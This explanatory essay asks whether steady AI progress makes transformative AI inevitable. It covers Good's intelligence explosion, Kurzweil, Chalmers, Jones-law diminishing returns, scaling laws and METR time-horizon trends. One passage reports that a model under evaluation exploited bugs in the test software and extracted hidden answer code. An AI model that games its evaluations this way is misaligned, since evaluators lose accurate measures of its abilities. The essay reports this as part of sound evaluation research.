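# Is Continued AI Progress Guaranteed? Diminishing Research Returns and the Case for Inevitable Transformative AI

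## What is the argument that transformative AI is inevitable?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A common argument for expecting it is that AI systems have kept getting better, so they must sooner or later become transformative, and only the date is uncertain. This argument depends on the inevitability premise, the assumption that AI will keep improving and must therefore become transformative at some point. The argument has the following steps.

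1. AI will keep improving.
2. Transformative AI lies at a finite distance from the AI of today.
3. Therefore AI will become transformative, unless something stops the progress.

The best-known versions of this argument are about machines more intelligent than people, so whether they also apply to transformative AI depends on what "transformative" means.

### What counts as transformative

The term "transformative AI" became more common because older terms, such as "human-level AI" and "artificial general intelligence", focus on how closely a machine resembles a person, and a system could upend an economy without resembling a person. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared four definitions and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. Holden Karnofsky's, from 2016, requires a transition at least as significant as the agricultural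 or industrial revolution. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe also use the Industrial Revolution as their benchmark, while an earlier definition by Dafoe alone requires "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". Michael Horowitz's definition requires a system that can do more than a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence. A chatbot that translates, writes code and drafts contracts arguably meets that definition already, whatever its effect on the economy.

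Part of the disagreement arises because past technologies transformed society to different degrees. Nuclear weapons permanently changed warfare and diplomacy but have few economic uses. Electricity spread through nearly every industry. The Industrial Revolution, which in Britain ran from the mid-18th to the mid-19th century, began a period of self-sustaining economic growth that has lasted to the present, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone judge that no single technology since, including electricity, has had as broad an impact. They call all three changes "practically irreversible". How much the argument's second step must prove therefore depends heavily on the definition of transformative AI, since evidence that AI will matter as much as electricity would not be enough to show that it will matter as much as the Industrial Revolution.

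### Good's machine that designs machines

Most later versions of the argument build on an idea from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

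Good used "unquestionably" in a conditional claim about what happens once the first such machine exists. He was far more cautious about whether anyone would build it. He thought it "more probable than not" that this would happen within the twentieth century, and he listed this among conclusions that he described as primarily his own opinions. The century ended without an ultraintelligent machine, which counts against his timing but doesn't refute the conditional claim. *The Singularity Overview and Framework* (2012), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, also lists an "Explosion thesis" and an "Inevitability thesis" as separate claims with their own supporting arguments.

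On Good's account, progress towards the first machine is not automatic and continues for as long as somebody sees enough in the results to pay for more. He estimated that simulating all the neurons in a human brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. He doubted that anyone would put up more than a small fraction of that, and said even this might be hard to raise before the machine existed. He hoped that by about 1980, people and computers working in close partnership would produce work impressive enough to attract large grants.

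### Why progress would continue

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) argues that technology keeps improving because it is an evolutionary process with two feedback loops. Each generation of tools helps people build the next, and success attracts more money and effort. Any single method follows an S-shaped curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then leveling off as it nears its limits. A new method then takes over, and the overall trend continues. As evidence, Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculating machines and computers from across the twentieth century. These used five successive methods: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

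He also gave the theory a simple mathematical form. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Together these give

dW/dt = cW,

where c is a constant, and the solution is exponential growth. If spending on computers, N, also rises exponentially, the equation becomes dW/dt = cNW, and the growth rate itself climbs. The conclusion depends heavily on the proportionality. Twice the computing power has to yield new knowledge twice as fast, however much people already know, and each addition to knowledge has to be worth as much as the last. Kurzweil calls his assumption about V conservative, because independent innovations multiply one another's effects. But if discoveries become harder to find as the stock of knowledge grows, the feedback weakens,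 and the equations contain no term for that.

Kurzweil considered the objection that exponential trends run out of resources, as rabbits in Australia ran out of food and space. He answered that technology draws on its own growing order and on human ingenuity, which are "relatively unbounded", and that the physical limits of matter and energy would not constrain it during this century, though they would within a couple of centuries. The more serious gap for a theory of AI is that his data concern hardware. Kurzweil himself wrote that enough computing power is necessary but not sufficient for human-level machines, and he named as one of his forecast's principal assumptions that machines can emulate human thinking. He expected scientists to close the gap by scanning the brain and copying its design.

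Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and author, bases the same premise on human motives. In his TED talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* (Harris, 2016), he asks the audience to imagine two doors. Behind one, people stop improving intelligent machines. Behind the other, they keep improving them until the machines are smarter than people. He argues that people will continue if they can, because intelligence is so valuable, and that only something on the scale of nuclear war, a pandemic or an asteroid impact could stop them for good. He adds that "the rate of progress doesn't matter, because any progress is enough".

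This is a good argument that people will keep trying to build better machines, but a weaker one that they will keep succeeding. The phrase "if we are at all able to" makes the difference easy to miss. The two doors leave out a case in which civilisation survives and everybody still wants better machines, but each year of research yields less than the year before.

### Why the goal would be within reach

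For the claim that the goal lies at a finite distance, Harris appeals to the brain. Brains are made of atoms and have general intelligence, so matter can have general intelligence, and people who go on building more intelligent systems will get there "unless we are interrupted". The philosopher David Chalmers had already worked out a much more careful version. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for AI as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises, in outline, are:

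1. AI will arrive within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.

It follows that AI++ will also arrive within centuries, allowing an extra century or so for the later steps. Chalmers qualifies every premise and the conclusion with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from exercising their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a disaster or a decision not to build them. This definition does not cover everything that could prevent superintelligence. If it did, the conclusion would be close to trivial, because it would mean only that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it.

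Chalmers defends the first of these premises with two arguments. The first is that the brain is a machine, that people will before long be able to emulate it by simulating its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that an emulated brain would be AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Neither argument relies on trends in AI performance, which Chalmers distrusted. He thought software a bigger bottleneck than hardware, noted that every path to AI had "proved surprisingly difficult to date", and put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at only somewhat over one half. He still relies on continued progress in general, since he bases his confidence that people will be able to emulate a brain on the advance of science and the absence of any visible limit to it.

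The step from AI to AI+ depends on the method that produces the first human-level system. Engineers who get there by machine learning can probably improve the learning algorithm and go further, but improving a copy of a brain only makes the copy more faithful. Chalmers's argument for the step to AI++ relies on a proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He calls this the most crucial assumption in the argument and describes how it could fail. A 10% gain in intelligence might yield only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The philosopher David Thorstad also challenges this part of the argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022). He argues that the idea of self-improving systems quickly becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than people rests on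 scientifically implausible assumptions about growth, and that Chalmers's defence does not overcome the case for doubt.

The argument shows that the distance to human-level AI is finite but not how large it is, and attempts to measure it were rough. In an early version of his argument, Good (1962) supposed that the main hurdle would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would then cost many times more, and one with the baby Newton's only a small percentage more than that. Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to estimate that a human brain performs 20 million billion calculations per second. He added that an error of several orders of magnitude would move his dates by only a few years, which holds only as long as the exponential growth of computing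 power does not slow.

All of these authors also move quickly from claims about intelligence to claims about its effects. Good wrote that the explosion would "transform society in an unimaginable way", and Chalmers wrote that systems with superintelligent outputs would have a transformative impact on the world. Both may well be right about machines that far exceed every human. But more modest systems might come first, and linking their capabilities to economic change requires a separate argument.

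### What improves when AI improves

These arguments use the word "improvement" loosely, and researchers now split it into parts they can estimate. One part is training compute, the amount of calculation developers use to train a model. Another is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability, so efficiency doubles when the compute needed halves.

Suppose that a company trains a model with 100 units of compute. A year later it trains another with 400 units, using new methods that need only half as much compute for the same result. The new model will be about as capable as one that the old methods would have produced with 800 units. Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, has risen eightfold, with a factor of four from more compute and a factor of two from better methods. Because the two factors multiply,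 fast growth in one can hide a slowdown in the other. Effective compute measures what goes into a model, so an eightfold rise does not make the model eight times as capable, let alone eight times as useful.

Better algorithms come from research effort, which consists of human researchers, computing power (compute) for experiments, and compute for running AI systems that do research. Experiment compute is used to test research ideas rather than to train the model a company releases. For example, a researcher may train several small models with a new training method and several without it to see whether the method helps. AI systems can now do some of this work, writing the code or running the experiments.

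For the labour that AI contributes, the philosopher Toby Ord sets out a second multiplication. In the models that Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines, AI research labour is

L = CA,

where C is the compute devoted to the work and A is the computational efficiency of the AI systems. If the systems come to need half as much compute for the same task, the same chips do twice as much research. This is Good's loop in a form that people can try to measure. Research raises efficiency, and efficiency adds to the labour available for research, which under some conditions could make progress accelerate without more people or chips. The equation leaves human researchers out; a model with both kinds of labour, as Ord notes, is possible but more complicated.

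### Continuing, arriving and arriving soon

Calling transformative AI inevitable combines three claims that need different evidence: that AI progress will continue, that it will reach human-level intelligence, and that human-level AI will transform the economy when it arrives. The first depends on the supply of money, compute and workable ideas, and it is the claim that Kurzweil's feedback loops and Harris's two doors mainly support. The second depends on how much the gains add up to, because improvement could go on forever in steps that shrink so fast that their total stays short of the target. The arguments from the brain and from evolution, if they succeed, show that people can build human-level intelligence, but not that the present line of improvement leads to it or that it would transform the economy on arrival.

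How soon transformative AI arrives depends on the rate of progress, and proponents of the argument hardly agree on the timing. Good expected his machine by 2000, Chalmers allowed for centuries, and Harris called any appeal to the time remaining a "total non sequitur". That may be fair for Harris's purpose, which was to persuade people to prepare, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know when transformative AI will arrive. Suppose it needs 1,000 times today's effective compute. Effective compute would reach that level in ten years if it doubled every year, but would take almost 700 years if it grew by 1% a year.

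## Does steady improvement have to reach every goal?

Steady improvement does not have to reach every goal, because a quantity can rise forever without passing a fixed level. For example, the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … grows with every term, but after n terms it equals 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which is always less than 1. It therefore never reaches 1.1, even though each term brings it closer. Similarly, the claim that AI will keep improving does not imply that it will pass a given point. That conclusion also requires a premise about how quickly the gains shrink.

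### Gains that shrink

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) used this arithmetic against the idea of runaway self-improvement. He pointed out that a system could improve itself infinitely many times while its intelligence never passed some fixed limit. If each generation adds half as much as the last, the system never gets beyond double its starting level. Walsh still expected machines to surpass human intelligence in 30 or 40 years, and doubted only that an exponential takeoff would follow.

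The bound can be surprisingly low. In Chalmers's example, intelligence rises by 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, with each gain half the one before. Multiplying 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 and all the later factors gives about 1.21, so even an endless series of ever more intelligent machines would never be more than about 21% above the starting level.

But shrinking gains can also add up without limit. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), a reply to Walsh, gives the example of the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, whose sum eventually passes every number. The sum grows slowly, taking 12,367 terms to pass 10 and more than 272 million to pass 20. Evidence that gains in AI are getting smaller therefore doesn't show that they will stop short of a goal. A finite record can't settle whether they will, because a series with a finite sum and one that grows without limit can have the same first thousand terms.

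The computer scientist Drew McDermott raised the problem of shrinking steps against Chalmers's argument for superintelligence. Chalmers replied in 2012 that his argument already excludes such steps, because it defines each new system as more intelligent than its predecessor by at least a fixed amount. The reply is logically correct. With a minimum step of 10%, for instance, 49 steps multiply intelligence by more than 100. But the argument still depends on the premise that a next step of that size is always available, and Chalmers conceded that he had no knockdown argument for this.

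Whether gains seem to shrink also depends on the scale used to measure them. In an example adapted from Ord, a system's error rate halves every year. Its success rate rises from 90% to 95% to 97.5%, in ever smaller steps towards 100%, while its average number of tasks per failure doubles from 10 to 20 to 40 and has no upper limit. Both scales describe the same progress, so on either one the system reaches a goal of one failure in 1,000 tasks after just under seven years. A flattening curve alone is therefore weak evidence that a goal is out of reach.

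### The Jones law of research

To say more than this, one needs an account of where the gains come from. The standard one is due to the economist Charles Jones. Many growth models of the early 1990s implied that a larger research effort would make an economy grow faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised economies contradicts this, and proposed a modified model that fits the record. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply the model to AI. With A for algorithmic efficiency and R for research effort, the law is

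dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β).

The left-hand side is the rate at which efficiency improves, and δ is a constant that sets the overall productivity of research. The exponent λ, usually between 0 and 1, allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1/2, a company must quadruple its research effort to double the pace. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, δR^λ/A^β. If β is 1 and effort stays constant, each doubling of efficiency halves this growth rate.

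Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of why β should be positive in AI. Researchers improved models by removing duplicated text from the training data and by correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both gains were relatively easy, and nobody can make the same discovery twice. Kurzweil's equation dW/dt = cNW has the same form as the Jones law with λ = 1 and β = 0, which is why progress in it never slows down.

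Past discoveries can help researchers even when β is positive. Jones (2021) explains in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that when β is between 0 and 1, earlier ideas help researchers add more in absolute terms, but not enough to keep the percentage growth rate constant. When β is above 1, even the absolute additions get smaller.

The law can be solved for A in two steps. Multiplying both sides by βA^(β−1) gives

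βA^(β−1) dA/dt = βδ R^λ.

The left-hand side is now the rate of change of A^β. Adding up both sides from time 0, when efficiency is A₀, to time t gives

A^β = A₀^β + βδ ∫ R^λ dt.

The integral is the total research effort so far, discounted for duplication. Nothing else that affects efficiency changes over time. Efficiency grows without limit if this total does, however large β is, and levels off if the total approaches a finite number. With constant effort, the total rises by the same amount every year, so efficiency eventually passes any given level, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

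### Three paths for research effort

Suppose that λ and β are both 1, that efficiency starts at 1, and that the initial research effort would double efficiency in a year if it stayed constant. Efficiency is then 1 plus the total effort so far, measured in years of work at the initial level. The table shows efficiency as a multiple of its starting value.

| Research effort | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | In the long run |
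|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 2 | 6 | 11 | No limit, but ever slower growth |
| Doubles every year | 2.4 | 46 | 1,477 | One doubling a year |
| Halves every year | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 | Never passes about 2.44 |

With constant effort, efficiency after t years is 1 + t. Efficiency takes 1,023 years to double ten times, a factor of 1,024, and the tenth doubling alone takes 512 years. The inevitability premise is true in this case, but it is of little use to anyone planning for the next few decades.

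When effort doubles every year, efficiency is 1 + (2^t − 1)/ln 2, and ten doublings take about nine and a half years. Growth settles into one doubling a year because effort rises just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. More generally, as Jones shows, efficiency can grow at a steady rate only if R^λ rises in proportion to A^β, so its growth rate is λ/β times that of research effort. AI can therefore keep improving at a steady exponential rate even as ideas become much harder to find, provided that somebody keeps paying for exponentially more research or AI systems supply it.

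When effort halves every year, all future research adds up to only 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, years of work at the initial level. Efficiency never passes 2.44, although it rises every day. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, gives the general formula for effort that shrinks exponentially at rate η, starting from a growth rate g:

limit of A = A₀ (1 + βg/(λη))^(1/β).

He considers a world population that declines because families have fewer than two children on average. Using values of λ and β estimated from the historical record, he calculates that if living standards start out growing at 1% a year and the population shrinks by 1% a year, income per person eventually levels off at about 1.6 to 1.9 times its present level. Even if ideas never get harder to find (β = 0), income levels off at about 2.7 times its present level.

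Efficiency can rise without limit even if effort declines. If effort in each later year were 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on of the first year's, the total would follow the harmonic series and efficiency would keep rising forever, though extremely slowly. Efficiency reaches a limit when effort falls fast enough for the discounted total to stay finite.

These times depend heavily on β. If effort stays constant, λ is 1 and the first doubling takes one year, then ten doublings take about 20 years when β is 0.2, the value Jones reports for the density of transistors on chips. They take about 153 million years when β is 3, his rough figure for the productivity of the whole U.S. economy. A theorem that efficiency has no upper limit applies to both cases.

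The law is also a simplification. It treats research effort as a single quantity, so that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that, on this assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The law also usually treats λ and β as constants, an assumption that Cunningham and colleagues deliberately avoid.

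### Ceilings

In the Jones law, diminishing returns can slow progress to a crawl but can never stop it while enough research continues. Ord observes that this comes from the choice of equation. A power law such as A^(1−β) treats every scale alike, so it has no special level at which progress runs out, and it is very easy to write equations that do. The best-known adds a ceiling K to exponential growth:

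dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K).

The growth rate is k(1 − A/K). When A is 1% of the ceiling K, growth is only 1% slower than it would be without a ceiling, which is too small a difference for any measurement of AI progress to detect. Fewer than six doublings later, A reaches half of K and the growth rate has fallen to half of k. A long record of smooth exponential growth is therefore poor evidence about how far away a ceiling is.

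Algorithms must have some ceiling, because a fixed set of chips can run only a finite, though astronomically large, number of distinct programs, and at least one of them must be the best. Progress might stop before reaching that ceiling. Ord suggests that the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible program for the same amount of computing, and that the available training data may lack information that some skills require. Progress on a single component can end even sooner. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, a small program that performs a particular operation on a chip. If a kernel runs at 50% efficiency, further work can at most double its efficiency, whereas other algorithms have already improved by orders of magnitude.

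Nobody knows how close the limits on AI progress are. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, note that friction usually turns explosive growth in finite natural systems into an S-shaped curve, and that the point at which this would happen to automated AI research is unknown. They think AI could keep advancing rapidly until at least the end of this decade, but might equally reach the natural limits of present methods by then. *The Singularity May Be Near* argues that ultimate limits may be too far away to matter in practice. That is plausible for the limits of physics but much less obvious for the limits of a particular method or data set.

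### What the brain proves

The human brain, to which Harris appealed, is the best evidence that physical limits don't rule out human-level intelligence. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) contrasts the brain, which runs on only about 20 watts, with the large amounts of energy used to train AI. It also describes current hardware as far from limits on the scale of Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. Physics therefore leaves a great deal of room for improvement.

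This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks human-level AI is physically impossible, but it leaves open whether researchers can find a design that works. Evolution found one, which seems to suggest the search is manageable, but Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out a selection effect. Even if intelligence evolves on only a tiny fraction of planets, everyone who wonders about the matter lives on one of them, so people would observe their own existence whether evolution had an easy task or extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom also found some evidence that the search is manageable, since intelligence seems to have evolved separately in animals such as octopuses. Chalmers took the problem seriously enough to make the argument from evolution secondary and rely mainly on brain emulation, which avoids the search by copying a working design.

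Emulation may take a long time, however. Chalmers guessed that scientists would be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well by the end of this century. He allowed another century for the remaining structure of the brain and a third for simulating a body and its surroundings. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates". A different route to human-level AI could be far quicker. According to Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that human-level AI would arrive in 2029. He based the date on an estimate of the brain's computing power and on Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. Predicting a date therefore requires further assumptions, such as the continuation of Moore's law, that the brain's existence does not guarantee.

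The brain is also little guide to how far beyond human ability machines could go. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to an upper limit on intelligence. Walsh agrees there is no reason to place the limit near human level, but sees equally little reason to assume it is far above. This disagreement may matter less for transformative AI than it seems, because a limit on intelligence would not limit how fast machines work or how many there are. Chalmers imagines a machine that does in one second what the Manhattan Project's scientists did in five years. Such a machine could change the world without being more intelligent than they were.

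### What could interrupt the process

Chalmers sets aside two kinds of defeaters in his argument. Motivational defeaters are cases in which people or AI systems don't want to build more intelligent successors, or actively prevent others from doing so. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. He separately discusses structural obstacles, which arise within the process of improvement. These include an upper limit on intelligence, human designers not quite capable of building anything more intelligent than themselves, and diminishing returns, which he considers perhaps the most serious. He also considers the possibility that machines keep getting better at something like programming without gaining the other abilities people care about.

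This division matters because the phrase "absent defeaters" does not rule out structural obstacles. If returns diminish too quickly, the argument fails even in a peaceful and wealthy world where everyone wants better AI. In the Jones law, defeaters reduce R, β represents diminishing returns, and no term represents an upper limit on intelligence.

Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely, though he doubted that governments could suppress AI indefinitely. When he discussed the question with cadets and staff at the U.S. military academy at West Point, they agreed that the United States would not try to prevent human-level AI, because that would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first. Such competition makes a voluntary halt harder but can't make research more productive.

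The length of an interruption determines whether it defeats the argument or only delays progress. Under the Jones law, efficiency depends on total research effort, so if all research stopped for 50 years and then resumed at its old level, every later milestone would arrive 50 years late, provided nobody forgot anything in the meantime. The economist Michael Kremer found that Tasmania's stock of technology declined over thousands of years, which Jones mentions as a possible sign that knowledge can decay. Kremer thought such losses had limited importance for the world as a whole, but after a disaster large enough to stop AI research everywhere, researchers might have to resume from further back.

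## Has AI progress slowed, held steady or sped up?

On the two most widely used public measures, AI progress sped up in 2024 and had not slowed again by November 2026. This is consistent with the steeply diminishing returns in the formulas that led companies to build ever larger models. Those formulas describe how well a model predicts text, which is only loosely related to what it can do, and developers have also found ways to improve models besides making them larger.

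### Diminishing returns in the scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text. A scaling law relates its average prediction error to the model's size, the amount of training data or the training compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that error falls as a small power of compute. With E for error, C for training compute and k for a constant, their law is roughly

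E = kC^(−0.05).

Ten times as much compute reduces the error by only about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89. Halving the error takes about a million times as much compute (2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰). If compute grew fourfold every year, each halving would take ten years.

The formula treats all error as reducible, although no model could predict text perfectly. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) allows for an irreducible part, and its figures imply that halving the rest takes roughly 90 times as much compute. That is far less than a million times, but the returns still diminish.

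Ord calls the contrast between these poor returns and AI's rapid progress the "scaling paradox". Part of the explanation is that the error is averaged over every word, and most words are poor tests of ability. Suppose that one word in 1,000 is the answer to a calculation, and that a better model raises the probability it gives to the right answer from 0.7% to 95%. The model now gets almost all of these calculations right instead of almost none, but an average error of 2 would fall only to about 1.995 in the logarithmic units researchers use, a drop of a quarter of one percent.

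Long tasks also magnify differences in reliability. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that errs on 2% of steps succeeds 13% of the time, while one that errs on 1% succeeds 37% of the time. The rest of the explanation is that companies bought far more compute, and they cannot keep increasing their purchases at the same rate forever.

Models' abilities can show diminishing returns too. In an early analysis of AI-written programs, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the pass rate from about 65% to 75%. Spending $1 billion would raise it only to about 80%, and $1 trillion to 90%. Yet the record pass rates were already higher than those figures, because users had found better ways to apply existing models. A scaling law assumes a fixed method, so it leaves out this kind of progress.

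### Predictions of a wall

In November 2024, several news organisations reported that larger models were bringing smaller gains. According to The Information, a technology news site, OpenAI's next large model improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The scaling laws describe pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns to predict text.

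These reports may well have been right about pretraining, but OpenAI had already released its first reasoning model, o1, that September. Developers train such models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so developers can improve the answers by letting it reason for longer. Both methods can improve a model without a larger round of pretraining.

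Doubts returned in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 to a mixed reception. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) said there had been reasonably good arguments for expecting much faster progress that year, which might have produced a model with an eight-hour time horizon by August. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5's was a little over two hours. Greenblatt concluded that progress in 2025 was probably somewhat faster than the historical rate, but without any very large jumps.

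Progress did not slow after GPT-5, although some people had taken that model as a sign that it would. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast, made before that result, that the best models would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with 40 hours as the 80th percentile. The forecaster soon judged 24 hours too low, partly because Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least some of the time.

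*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, makes a more careful prediction of a slowdown. It argues that the compute used for reinforcement learning could grow very quickly while it was a small share of the total, but not once it was a large share. It therefore predicts that progress will return to its slower, pre-2024 pace in 2026 or 2027. Public measures showed no clear sign of this by November 2026, but the prediction also covers 2027.

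### What the time horizon shows

The time horizon comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it to express AI ability in human terms. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then has a model attempt each task several times and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes people t minutes, the model's probability of success, p, is given by

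ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

A higher α means a more capable model, and a higher β means success falls faster as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left-hand side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. METR also calculates a horizon at 80% reliability, which is much shorter. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts it at about one hour for Opus 4.6.

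The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long a model works on it, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance of completing every two-hour task. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 solved about a third every time, failed another third every time and had mixed results on the rest.

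In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the trend. The table shows how long the best models' time horizon took to double, with confidence intervals where METR provides them.

| Models released | Original tasks | Enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days, using original results for models before 2023 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
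| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Both columns show a marked acceleration. A doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6 each year, and one of 89 days multiplies it by 17. But the choice of tasks also affects the estimate, since switching to the new set alone shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. The estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend. For example, Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, has an estimated horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729.

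The trend is more reliable than the individual estimates because many errors affect every model alike. If METR's human times are all twice as long as they should be, every horizon is doubled too, but the doubling time stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, while the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A bias could still distort the trend if METR's most skilled testers worked on the hardest tasks, because those tasks would look shorter than they are. The public data are not enough to determine whether this happened.

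Longer reasoning cannot explain all of the recent progress either. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a test of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from 2026, on problems it had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had forecast that the time horizon of such models might pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They now estimate that Astra's time horizon is probably already 15 to 40 minutes, although it solved so many of the problems that they can't be very precise.

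### When models outgrow the test

METR has had similar trouble with its own tasks. Its enlarged set has only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them. Since May 2026 it has warned that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable. Todd extrapolated a horizon of around 40 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but the longest task in the set takes only about 30 hours.

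In June 2026, METR tested the next version, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR described the results as consistent with "a roughly on-trend capability advancement", but because the tasks were so easy for the model, METR could hardly have detected a somewhat faster advance. METR also found that the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and that it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task.

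Cheating is a separate problem. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that month, the model exploited bugs in the test software and, in one task, extracted hidden code containing the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored these attempts.

METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues used these tasks for a new assessment in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgment. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its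 staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The fast trend is therefore clearest for work that a program can check, which is also the work that suits reinforcement learning best.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) deals with outgrown tests by combining many benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, into one score. Todd gives the number of benchmarks as 37. The method estimates a capability C for every model and a difficulty D for every benchmark at the same time, on the assumption that a model's expected score is roughly

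1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a is larger for benchmarks that separate strong models from weak ones more sharply. An old benchmark that new models have nearly solved and a new one that old models fail completely can then share a scale, provided that enough models in between have taken both. The scale itself has no natural zero or unit. Epoch fixes it by assigning scores to reference models, such as 130 to the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024.

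Todd reports that Epoch dates the start of a faster trend to early 2024, so progress on this index was speeding up while people were predicting that AI progress would stall. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives scores of 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 166 for GPT-6 Astra. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that this is higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted.

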